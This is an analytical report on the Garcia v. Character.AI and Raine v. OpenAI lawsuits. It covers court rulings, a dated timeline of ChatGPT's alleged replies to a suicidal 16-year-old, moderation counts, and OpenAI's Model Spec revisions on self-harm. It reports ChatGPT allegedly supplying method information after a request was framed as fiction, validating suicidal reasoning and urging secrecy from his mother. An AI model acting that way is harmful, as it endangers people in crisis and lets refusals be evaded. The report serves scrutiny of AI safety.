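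The company also disputed who had written some of the messages. Users could edit a character's replies, and Character.AI said that Setzer had edited a number of them to make them sexually explicit. Garcia's lawyers accept that some of the messages they recovered are labeled "edited", but argue that they cannot tell whether the originals were milder or worse, and that the company should have the originals. They also state that, to their knowledge, nobody altered the screenshots in the complaint except where that label appears.

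This defence applies better to the sexual messages than to the replies about suicide, because the company's public claim was about explicit content. Edits could still have affected the replies about suicide indirectly. An edited reply stays in the conversation and the model continues from the new wording, so one edit can influence many later replies. Only the company's records could show how often that happened. But even if Setzer's edits shaped the conversation, they would not explain why the app offered no help to a 14-year-old who said he wanted to die.

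In court, the company's main argument was about free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court-awarded damages. Character.AI relied on the public's right to receive information and ideas, so it did not need to claim that a chatbot has rights of its own. *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights*, a critical essay by O'Shea, who campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, quotes the motion at length. The company warned that liability would have a chilling effect on the whole AI industry, and that the changes Garcia wanted, such as stopping characters from appearing to be real people, would restrict what millions of users could read and write.

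*Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an analysis from the think tank AEI, found extensive case law supporting Character.AI's claim that courts dismiss such suits at an early stage, including suits over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. O'Shea notes that the earlier cases involved music, television and video games. Garcia replied that speech requires someone who intends to express something, and that a language model produces sentences without understanding them. Unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, the character's replies to Setzer were generated in response to what he had just disclosed.

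### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Anne Conway heard the arguments in April 2025 and ruled on 21 May. She allowed most of the suit to continue, including the claims of wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The order reprints some of Setzer's messages, but only as allegations.

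Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported. She drew on Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion on social media moderation. Barrett had suggested that a person may be expressing a view when software carries out their decision to exclude a message, but that the answer could differ when a company leaves the judgement to an AI model. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so it could still make a free speech argument later.

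A finding that the output was speech would not necessarily have ended the case, although O'Shea thinks it would have and so calls this a make-or-break question. Some speech, such as incitement, is not constitutionally protected, and Garcia's complaint also attacked features of the app that are hard to describe as speech, such as its lack of age checks.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, criticised the ruling. Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. It also notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Character.AI therefore could not count on prompt review by an appeal court, which might have disagreed with Conway.

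Conway was more definite on product liability, holding that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This qualification may explain why lawyers disagree about whether the ruling settled the question. She also found that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk of harm or to take sufficient precautions.

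The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to a crisis response. The lack of a pop-up is part of the app's design, so a jury could treat it as a defect. The reply that dismissed Setzer's doubts looks like expression because it is a sentence, but it came from a model that the company had trained and released. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. At a trial, the two sides would probably have argued about where the design ended and the expression began.

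The claims against Google were less secure. Conway let Garcia argue that Google had aided Character.AI, partly by supplying specialised cloud computing. Conway inferred that Google knew of the danger because it had earlier refused to release a similar chatbot. The law professor Goldman observes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider what either company had since done to fix the problems. Such evidence could have reversed the result before any trial.

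### Settlement without findings

The two sides exchanged documents and questioned witnesses over the next months, under a timetable that ran until 4 May 2026. Shazeer handed over about 430 documents, and the family's lawyers questioned him under oath, including about the hidden message. He was still asking the court to release him from the case, arguing that he had no connection to Florida.

The suit ended before that evidence reached a jury. The January 2026 settlement in principle covered five cases that families had brought in four states. It included no admission of liability, and its terms are confidential. The 90-day period for completing the agreement or reopening Garcia's case ended in the spring. No announcement of a final settlement or reopened suit has come to light, so the parties probably completed the deal, but this is unconfirmed. No court decided whether the app was defective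 or whether its replies contributed to Setzer's death, and his last message to the character has not been made public.

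## September 2024 to April 2025: Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine's parents have published far more of their son's conversations than Garcia did of her son's, and most of the exchanges are dated. His case therefore best shows how a chatbot's crisis responses changed over a long relationship. The fullest account is Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, though it includes only the exchanges that their side selected.

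Adam lived in California with his parents, Matthew and Maria, and had three siblings. He liked basketball and was thinking of studying medicine. Matthew Raine (2025) told the Senate that his son had been optimistic about the future until his final weeks, and that the family had no idea he was suicidal. At first they weren't sure whether his death was a mistake. About a week later they got into his phone, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media.

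### From schoolwork to a first disclosure

In the autumn of 2024, Adam asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War. He also used it to compare universities, to ask which degrees could lead to medicine and, in October, to study California's driving rules.

In late autumn, Adam began to write about himself. He told ChatGPT that he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad, and later that his grandmother and his dog had died and he felt nothing. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness, said that it can protect people after a loss, and offered to talk more. His parents object that it did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. That would have been sensible, but Adam had not yet mentioned suicide, and the reply was close to ordinary support.

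The complaint describes the next exchange in two ways. In the detailed account, Adam wrote that he saw life as meaningless. ChatGPT named two schools of philosophy that fitted his outlook, added that people can still choose how to live, and asked what mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family. The complaint's introduction instead quotes a reply telling Adam that his mindset made sense. Both may be accurate, but a reader who saw only the introduction would imagine a more one-sided conversation.

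The earliest message about suicide in the complaint is from December. Adam wrote that his anxiety became severe, that he never acted on intrusive thoughts, and that thinking about suicide sometimes calmed him. ChatGPT told him that he was not alone and had no reason to feel ashamed, as a counsellor might, but then described such thoughts as a common way to cope. This was an early and fairly mild form of harmful validation, because it affirmed thinking about suicide as a way to cope as well as affirming his distress. In the quoted reply, ChatGPT did not refer him to help or ask whether he was safe.

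### January to March 2025

By January, Adam's parents allege, ChatGPT was giving him information about suicide methods. For months, they say, he would ask a question, ChatGPT would answer in detail and sometimes add crisis resources, and he would then ask for more. The lawyers call those resources perfunctory but do not quote them. If the dates are right, only weeks separated the first disclosure from the first dangerous information, so a long period of safe replies before a decline is unlikely.

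On 10 March Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It said he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide. He then said that he had made preparations several times and stopped. ChatGPT called this active suicidal ideation and told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to".

The printed lines of this exchange don't support Adam's parents' description of it as encouragement. ChatGPT stated the danger plainly and supported his hesitation, whereas the character Setzer talked to had dismissed his doubts. The excerpt contains no referral, but the lawyers cut some text from the middle, so the full exchange may include one.

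Adam's next messages were more urgent. The complaint places them between 10 and 21 March, without exact dates. He wrote that he was going to end his life that night and, some hours later, that he still wanted to. According to his parents' lawyers, ChatGPT answered each message with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then continued the conversation. Their account is good evidence that ChatGPT did suggest getting help, since the lawyers had strong reason to leave this out.

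The lawyers treat the continued conversation as a failure in itself, but a crisis counsellor would also keep talking to someone who planned to die that night, while trying to find out whether the person was in immediate danger and bring in somebody who could reach them. It's unclear from the complaint's summary whether ChatGPT tried to do either.

On 21 March Adam asked for method information again. ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources, but it provided the information once the request was presented as being for fiction. It had already acknowledged in the same conversation that he might be asking for himself.

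### Four attempts in two weeks

At 4:17 the next morning, Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to end his life. His parents allege that he had followed information it gave him. When he said he felt like an idiot, ChatGPT told him he wasn't, citing the attempt as evidence of his resolve, and then gave him more information about methods. He also told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his attempts, and it thanked him for trusting it.

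Two days later he told ChatGPT about a second attempt. ChatGPT said it was sorry and offered to stay with him. He sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether anyone would notice it. ChatGPT replied that people who knew him well might ask questions, then gave advice on hiding the injury.

Later in that exchange, Adam wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT treated her silence as proof that she could not see his pain, and told him that he was not invisible to it. A safer reply would have raised the possibility that she had not noticed and encouraged him to tell her. When Adam wrote that he would go through with it one day, ChatGPT answered that it would not try to talk him out of his feelings. The lawyers end the quotation there, partway through the reply.

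He reported a third attempt on 27 March. This time ChatGPT warned him twice that his life could be in danger and, according to the complaint, suggested medical attention. The lawyers say this was not "meaningful action". They quote the warnings but not the suggestion, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT told him to get help immediately or only mentioned it.

A few hours later, Adam described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. It offered to help him find someone safe to talk to if he ever wanted to, or to keep the matter between the two of them.

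This is the most damaging exchange about secrecy in the complaint. Adam had thought of a way to be stopped and was not asking how to hide his plans. ChatGPT discouraged the idea on the same day that it had warned him he might die.

At 1:23 on the morning of 4 April, Adam sent ChatGPT photographs of new injuries, and it gave first-aid advice. When he said the injuries were minor, it turned to his depression. He then sent another photograph and asked whether he should have the injuries checked. ChatGPT suggested medical attention and told him it was there with him. On this evidence, its persistence was low, meaning that it soon stopped recommending outside help after he brushed its concern aside.

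### The last week

Adam's parents allege that on 6 April ChatGPT took part in a conversation that romanticised suicide and responded with admiration to a detailed plan. The next day Adam called his suicide inevitable and said he wanted to go to the first day of school beforehand to see whether anything changed. ChatGPT told him this made complete sense and treated the outcome as already decided.

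Adam expressed some hope along with his wish to die in his conversations of both 10 March and 7 April. In March ChatGPT told him to listen to the part of himself that hesitated, but in April it accepted his hope of a change as one more step in the plan. This is the clearest sign in the published conversations that ChatGPT's replies got worse, although it rests on two replies that lawyers chose from thousands.

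According to the main narrative of the complaint, Adam wrote in the early hours of 10 April that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. He added that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT affirmed his reasoning and offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

The complaint dates this offer inconsistently. Paragraph 66 puts it on 10 April, the day before Adam died, but paragraph 8 puts it five days before his death. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, has placed it in the last hours of Adam's life, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a reposted news report. The words may be authentic whichever date is right, but the error weakens a sequence of events that depends on the lawyers' dating. Only the original time stamp can correct it.

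On the last night, the complaint alleges, ChatGPT helped Adam drink alcohol without his parents' knowledge. At 4:33 on the morning of 11 April he sent a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT answered with method information and offered to listen without judgement. After he made his intention clearer, it said it knew what he was asking and would not use therapeutic language or the usual reassurances. It then affirmed his reasons for wanting to die. His mother found him a few hours later.

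In that exchange ChatGPT also mentioned a date, months away, that Adam had given for his suicide. It therefore had access to at least one earlier disclosure, either in its context window or through memory, so a complete loss of context cannot explain the final reply. Nobody has established that Setzer's chatbot had such access at the time of the last message his family has published. The distant date may have made the danger to Adam appear less immediate, but nothing in the excerpt shows that it affected the answer.

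### Referrals alongside harmful replies

The table lists what Adam's parents allege at each step. "None quoted" means the complaint doesn't quote or describe such a reply at that step, though the full log may contain one.

| Date | What Adam wrote about | Referral | Validation of suicidal reasoning | Advice towards secrecy | Method information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | Schoolwork and plans | Not needed | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
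| Late autumn | Loneliness, grief, lack of meaning | None, his parents say | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| December | First mention of suicide | None quoted | Yes, mild | None quoted | None quoted |
| From January 2025 | Questions about methods | Sometimes | None quoted | None quoted | Yes |
| 10 March | Suicidal thoughts and preparations | None quoted | No; supported his hesitation | None quoted | None quoted |
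| Between 10 and 21 March | Intention to die that night | Yes, after each message | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| 21 March | Further questions about methods | Yes, at first | None quoted | None quoted | Yes |
| 22 March | First attempt | None quoted | Yes | None quoted | Yes |
| 24 March | Second attempt | None quoted | Yes | Yes | None quoted |
| 27 March | Third attempt; his mother | Yes, to medical care | None quoted | Yes | None quoted |
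| 4 April | Fourth attempt | Yes, to medical care | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| 6–7 April | A plan and its timing | None quoted | Yes | None quoted | Yes |
| 10 April | His parents' feelings | None quoted | Yes | None quoted | None quoted |
| Night of 10–11 April | Preparations | None quoted | Yes | Yes, about alcohol | Yes |

ChatGPT gave Adam referrals and harmful replies within a few messages of each other on 21 March, and within hours on 27 March. The family's complaint includes times when ChatGPT warned Adam or urged him to seek help. This contradicts J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, who claimed in PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". Adam's father also saw messages "again and again" in the chats that encouraged Adam to contact a help line, according to an August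 2025 New York Times report reproduced by AI Incident Database.

This kind of inconsistency may be nearly as dangerous for a person in crisis as having no safeguard. When the same chatbot gives a referral and then information about methods, the person may start to see the referral as a formality that comes before the answer.

The kind of help ChatGPT recommended also changed. The complaint records crisis resources and suggestions to reach out in mid-March, only advice to get medical attention for the immediate injury or danger on 27 March and 4 April, and no referrals after that. This is consistent with referrals stopping as the relationship went on. But the lawyers describe the last week mostly through the replies they consider worst, and they had no reason to include every crisis number.

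### ChatGPT as the listener

In late autumn Adam had told ChatGPT that he lived for his family. By March he was telling it that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother, who he felt was friends with only the version of Adam he showed him. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only that version, while it had seen everything and was "still your friend". The complaint doesn't date this exchange, but PolitiFact, which saw portions of the transcript, places it on a Saturday in March, about two to six weeks before Adam's death. It could have been 22 March, the day he disclosed the first attempt, but the month had four other Saturdays.

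ChatGPT's reply was 384 words long, and the complaint quotes about 40 of them. The rest might include a suggestion that Adam talk to his brother, or more praise for the chatbot's own understanding. Still, the quoted lines cast doubt on a relationship he had just named as a possible source of support.

ChatGPT's offers to listen were not wrong in themselves, because a lonely person may need to feel heard before accepting a referral. Raine and Raine quote several replies, such as an invitation to talk more, that would be unremarkable in another conversation. But a chatbot cannot visit, remove a danger or notice that someone has stopped answering, so its offer to listen helps only if it leads to a person who can.

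Over the two weeks of attempts, ChatGPT's offers to listen increasingly took the place of outside help. On 22 March it accepted being the only one who knew. On 24 March it contrasted its attention with his mother's, and on 27 March it advised him against confiding in her. It also offered that day to help him choose someone to talk to, which was the closest it came to a referral in the exchange, but it put off that conversation until he felt ready. By the last night it was offering to listen when it should have given him a crisis number.

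This resembles how the character Setzer talked to made his safety depend on their relationship, although ChatGPT was not playing a fictional lover. The character asked for loyalty, while ChatGPT, in the published messages, more often gave Adam reasons to think other people would fail him. Adam had shown several times that he wanted someone at home to notice, so the advice went against an impulse that might have protected him.

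### Counting the messages

The family's lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They also report that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content over the seven months, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent.

The complaint also states that the flags increased from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. A steady rise from two or three to 20 over the about 19 weeks between the start of December and Adam's death would produce a little over 200 flags, well short of the total of 377. Some weeks must therefore have had well over 20 flags, or some of the 377 came before December.

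*News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint written from the plaintiffs' side, gives separate figures for the number of chats a day and the share that contained self-harm language. The last two columns below multiply these figures, taking "few dozen" to mean 36.

| Month in 2025 | Chats a day | Share with self-harm language | Such chats a day | Such chats a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
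| January | "Few dozen" | 1.6% | About 0.6 | About 4 |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 | 154 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 | 357 |

The April result is 51 chats a day, or about 357 a week. The complaint's figure for flagged messages that month is "over 20" a week. If the flags were close to 20, there were about 18 times as many chats as flagged messages. The monthly figures for March and the first eleven days of April also imply roughly 1,240 chats with self-harm language, more than three times the number of messages the system flagged over all seven months.

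These measures must be counting different things. The plaintiffs may have searched for certain words, while the moderation system estimated whether a message was about self-harm. Such a search would also count referrals to a suicide line and perhaps harmless figures of speech. The system could also have missed many dangerous messages. Neither side has publicly reconciled the two measures, so the gap alone doesn't show how much OpenAI's system missed.

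The meaning of "chat" is also unclear, but it is probably one message from Adam together with ChatGPT's reply. Adam spent an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March, so 200 separate conversations a day would have lasted only about a minute each. The complaint says elsewhere that the two eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, roughly twice the April figure of 300 chats.

The lawyers' claim that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold understates the increase their own figures imply. The share of chats with such language rose a little more than tenfold, from 1.6 to 17 percent. But the total number of chats was also growing, so the number with such language rose nearly ninetyfold, from less than one a day to 51 a day. The lawyers link the rise to a change in OpenAI's rules in February 2025, though Adam's worsening crisis could also have caused it.

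OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The Washington Post analysed account data from the family's lawyers and found 74 suicide warnings, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. These counts don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's includes directions to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), and the Post may not have counted a suggestion to talk to a relative as a warning.

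Both counts are small compared with the plaintiffs' estimate of chats with self-harm language. If OpenAI's true figure is close to 100 and all of those referrals came in March or April, about one in twelve of these chats would have included a referral. Not every message needs one, since a person may send ten messages about a single disclosure. Still, if the plaintiffs' shares are accurate, the comparison suggests that referrals were intermittent during the worst weeks.

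### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In a post the same day, OpenAI said that the complaint's excerpts lacked context and that its response supplied it, including "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

The objection about missing context is partly reasonable. The complaint prints only a tenth of one reply, and the lawyers' description of the 10 March exchange is harsher than the text. Context is less likely to justify the 27 March reply that discouraged Adam from letting someone find out. OpenAI would need to show that ChatGPT withdrew that advice or that the words meant something else in the full conversation.

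OpenAI's main evidence that its safeguards worked is that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which the complaint partly confirms. But this shows only that ChatGPT often referred him to help, and the family argues that it also gave him advice that no referral could make safe. In the filing, OpenAI blamed Adam's "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care", and said that he had tried to get around the safeguards. That puts much of the responsibility on a 16-year-old whose suicidal crisis may have impaired his judgement.

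OpenAI also pointed to Adam's history before he used ChatGPT. He had told the chatbot about "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm" over several years, including recurring suicidal thoughts, Claims Journal reported. According to Thubron, the company cited his statement that these thoughts began when he was 11. His parents' complaint includes a message in which he says much the same. This history makes it harder to argue that his suicidal thoughts began with ChatGPT, but it does not answer the allegation that the chatbot made an existing danger worse. A crisis response also matters most for people with such a history.

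In its answer, OpenAI also said that in the days and weeks before his death, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out for help to others, including people he trusted, and that they had ignored him. It argued that the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress" contributed to the harm.

In the press accounts of the filing, the only evidence that other people failed to respond is what Adam told the chatbot. His message about his mother on 24 March is probably one example. It shows that he felt ignored, but not that she saw the injury and chose to say nothing. His father says the family did not know. If ChatGPT advised Adam not to confide in his mother and not to let anyone find evidence of his plans, the company cannot treat other people's failure to respond as wholly separate from what its chatbot did.

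OpenAI also claimed in the filing, as Thubron summarises it, that Adam told ChatGPT he had increased his medication and that it made his depression worse and caused him to become suicidal. The published excerpts don't include this conversation. If OpenAI's account is correct, the medication is a possible contributing cause that the complaint leaves out, although Adam's own explanation is not a medical finding. The prescriber would also have been an obvious person for ChatGPT to recommend, since they could have reviewed the medication.

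Finally, OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which prohibited anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without the consent of a parent or guardian, and prohibited all users from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Users also had to agree to use the service at their own risk and not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. The company argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

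OpenAI's claim that this use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of its answer. It had been training its models since 2023 to respond to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, so it plainly expected some users to do so. Its argument from the age rule is also weak if, as the complaint alleges, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. A breach of the terms might still limit what OpenAI legally owes his parents, but it does not explain why a safeguard failed.

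OpenAI also defended its release of GPT-4o, which it said had passed thorough mental health testing. It invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that largely protects online platforms from liability for content on their services. It is unsettled whether the law covers text that a company's own model generates.

### The family's reply and the sealed logs

Edelson called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". In his statement, which 1001rss reproduces, he accused the company of ignoring the family's main facts, including that OpenAI released GPT-4o without full testing and that ChatGPT advised Adam against telling his parents. He said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. He responded to the company's point about its terms of use by saying that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

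His point about the last hours is stronger than his point about programming. The press accounts of the filing describe at length what others did or failed to do, but they describe no specific defence of ChatGPT's replies on the final night. However, a harmful reply does not prove that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to produce it, because a model can break its developer's rules.

In February 2026 OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, arguing in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that such cases involve many circumstances that the first filings often leave out. This request would be more persuasive if outsiders could read the conversations. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that the full chats were not public and that its reporters had worked from an analysis supplied by the family's lawyers (quoted on an ethics blog by Currier, 2025).

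The complete logs could settle several of these disputes. Time stamps would date the offer to write a letter and show whether the more than 100 directions to seek help became rarer after March. The missing parts of the replies would show whether ChatGPT softened or contradicted the lines that the lawyers quote. Researchers could also count Adam's disclosures by hand instead of relying on a keyword search or a classifier.

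The chat logs could also confirm what he told ChatGPT about medication and about the people he had approached. It would take testimony from those people to establish whether they understood him, and medical records to judge any effect of the medication.

No such examination of the logs has yet taken place in public. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the California cases in February 2026 and put them on hold until a trial judge was in place (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had got as far as approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

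## 2022 to 2025: OpenAI's rules and monitoring for self-harm

In October 2025, Adam Raine's parents amended their lawsuit against OpenAI to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages, according to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025). The family's lawyers' main new argument is that OpenAI twice relaxed its written instructions for how its models should respond to suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep people talking to ChatGPT. Outsiders can check this claim better than most in the case because the wording of the instructions is public.

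### July 2022: refuse inappropriate content

OpenAI used its first published guidelines in fine-tuning ChatGPT, according to a catalogue entry for the document, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. The passage that Raine and Raine reproduce seems to address the people who prepared training examples. They were to have the assistant refuse requests for inappropriate content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The passage lists seven categories of such content, including self-harm, which it defines as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide. Long before the lawsuit, Fortune (2023) described the same guidelines, with the same date and the same instruction to decline.

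A request for method information fits that definition reasonably well, so the guidelines required a refusal. A disclosure is different, because someone who writes that they want to die is not requesting content. The passage that the lawyers reproduce is narrower than their claim that ChatGPT had to refuse "any discussion of suicide". OpenAI says it was already training its models in early 2023 to respond with sympathy and a referral. If that is right, a bare refusal had stopped being the intended answer to a disclosure more than a year before the first change that the lawyers blame.

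### May 2024: let the user feel heard

On 8 May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) published the first draft of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Users and app developers could override the draft's defaults but not its rules. One rule was that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and in an example under it, the model refused to give advice on suicide.

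By default, the model was to give users who discussed their mental health space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable. It was not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers' excerpt ends just before a sentence that refers back to the rule against enabling self-harm, although the lawyers mention that rule elsewhere.

Their claim that the Model Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT is too simple. OpenAI intended the document to guide people creating data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model towards the replies people prefer. OpenAI said in the draft that it had not yet used the document in its current form, though parts came from older training documents. Some of the advice on mental health may therefore have shaped ChatGPT before May 2024, and some may not have affected it until months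 later.

### February 2025: take extra care

The revision of 12 February 2025 ranked its instructions by authority. OpenAI (2025) put the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at the highest level, called platform, so neither developers nor users could override it. The new wording also required the model to convey that people and resources could help, and always to advise users in imminent danger to get help immediately.

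As the lawyers say, this version's list of disallowed content does not include self-harm. The self-harm ban is in a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", with a sample answer that refuses to give method information. The lawyers say OpenAI moved self-harm to that section and merely told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but they acknowledge the ban in a later paragraph and call it ineffective. Ostrovsky also noted that the ban remained after the revision.

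The move may have been partly editorial. In the 2024 draft, the ban shared a heading with a rule about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an outside commentary on that draft, recommended separating the two, and the revision did. OpenAI has not said whether the recommendation was the reason.

OpenAI changed its advice on mental health more than its ban on method information. It now warned the model against normalising harmful behaviour, which is a stricter standard. But where it had simply told the model to encourage users to seek support, it now told the model to "gently encourage" them to consider it "when appropriate". It also changed the rule that the model "should not" change or quit the conversation to "should never". The lawyers therefore have a fair point about referrals and about staying in the conversation, but OpenAI kept the ban.

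| | July 2022 guidelines | Model Spec, May 2024 | Model Spec, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of suicidal thoughts | No instruction in the passage the lawyers reproduce | Let the user feel heard, encourage support, give crisis resources when applicable | Acknowledge feelings, gently encourage support or give crisis resources when appropriate; always advise immediate help in imminent danger |
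| Request for method information | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, and refer the user to help |
| Ending the conversation | No instruction in that passage | Should not | Should never |

### Whether the rules conflicted

The lawyers say the Model Spec contained an unresolvable contradiction because it required ChatGPT to keep talking about suicide without reinforcing it. "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems," Jay Edelson told Ostrovsky.

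The two instructions are compatible on paper, because the ban outranks the advice to stay and a model can refuse to give method information without ending the conversation. The sample answer in the February version declines the request, recommends contacting a trusted person, a professional or the 988 line, and offers to keep listening. A separate example lists unacceptable answers to a disclosure, including one that changes the subject and one that tells the user to find a therapist but offers no sympathy. The advice to stay seems to have been aimed at replies like these.

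A second alleged contradiction depends on a mistake about dates. The lawyers claim that the rushed release of GPT-4o produced rules forbidding the model to ask what a user intended. But the May 2024 draft encouraged clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The prohibition they describe appears in the February 2025 version, in a passage about illicit behaviour. Under that passage, the model should assume good intentions only where no other rule forbids the answer, and the self-harm ban is such a rule.

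Ambiguous requests are harder. A technical question that doesn't mention suicide may look permissible, and the model may not ask about the user's purpose before deciding. But under the February version, the model was also supposed to consider context and any available history, and to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant. By Adam's last night, that context left little doubt about what he meant. These instructions contradict the lawyers' claim that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore the accumulated evidence and assume innocent intent each time.

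The lawyers do not stress another part of the Model Spec that is poorly suited to suicidal users. The 2024 draft included a default headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", and the 2025 version told the model to support users' explorations without trying to influence their conclusions. That is reasonable in a political discussion, but a safe crisis response has to favour one conclusion. On 24 March, ChatGPT told Adam that it would not try to talk him out of his feelings.

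The self-harm ban should have prevailed there too. But a trained model does not necessarily apply written rules in order of priority. If most of its training examples reward warmth and deference, it may respond that way even when the ban should have stopped it. Edelson's argument is plausible in this weaker form, but testing it would require OpenAI's training data and internal evaluations.

The opposite explanation is that ChatGPT broke its rules. OpenAI stated in the February version that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and has since described the document as partly a target. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibited. That failure concerned flattery in general, but it shows that the model did not always follow the document's rules.

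The lawyers present ChatGPT's reply of 10 April, which offered to help Adam write to his parents, as an example of the February rules in practice because it acknowledged emotion, gave reassurance and kept the conversation going. The tone does match those instructions, but the reply also affirmed Adam's suicidal reasoning, which the same document forbade. The reply is therefore better evidence that the ban failed than that the model followed its rules.

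### Whether the revision increased Adam's use

The lawyers also cite changes in Adam's ChatGPT use after the revision. His daily use rose from under an hour in December to several times that by March, and more of his chats contained self-harm language.

This timing is weak evidence that the revision was responsible. The published monthly figures omit February, so they can't show whether his use rose sharply after February 12 or was already increasing. His parents say the chatbot first gave him information about methods in January, when the May 2024 draft was still current. His worsening crisis might also have led him to use the chatbot more, whatever the rules were.

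The February version of the Model Spec required each model to follow the version it was trained on, so models could lag behind the current text. OpenAI has not disclosed which version, if any, shaped the model Adam was using in March.

A better test would compare many users before and after each update to the model, especially those who had already disclosed suicidal thoughts. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024, but they allege it "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not know it first-hand. Even if the data exist, a court would need the rate per user, because a growing service has more conversations of every kind.

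The alleged motive is also unproven. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explained the revision as a commitment to customisability, transparency and intellectual freedom that kept guardrails against real harm. These reasons don't explain the wording on suicide. For *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, Dupré asked OpenAI why it had changed that guidance and whether it had consulted mental health experts. The company's statement listed its current safeguards but answered neither question.

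### Refusing or staying in the conversation

Adam's parents want OpenAI to restore what they describe as a clear rule against engaging with users about self-harm. They cite an open letter of 17 September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT reply immediately to any expression of suicidal thoughts. It would say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust and to 988. The letter is the best clinical support for the family's position, but as quoted, it covers what ChatGPT should tell the person first and doesn't require it to stop answering afterwards.

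Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, perhaps for the first time, may take a flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" as a rejection. They may also learn to write more vaguely, which makes the danger harder to detect. OpenAI's default is closer than a flat refusal to what crisis counsellors do.

The Model Spec's advice on mental health cites no clinical research. The comparison with a counsellor is also imperfect, because a counsellor can judge urgency from a person's voice, consult a supervisor and sometimes send someone to help.

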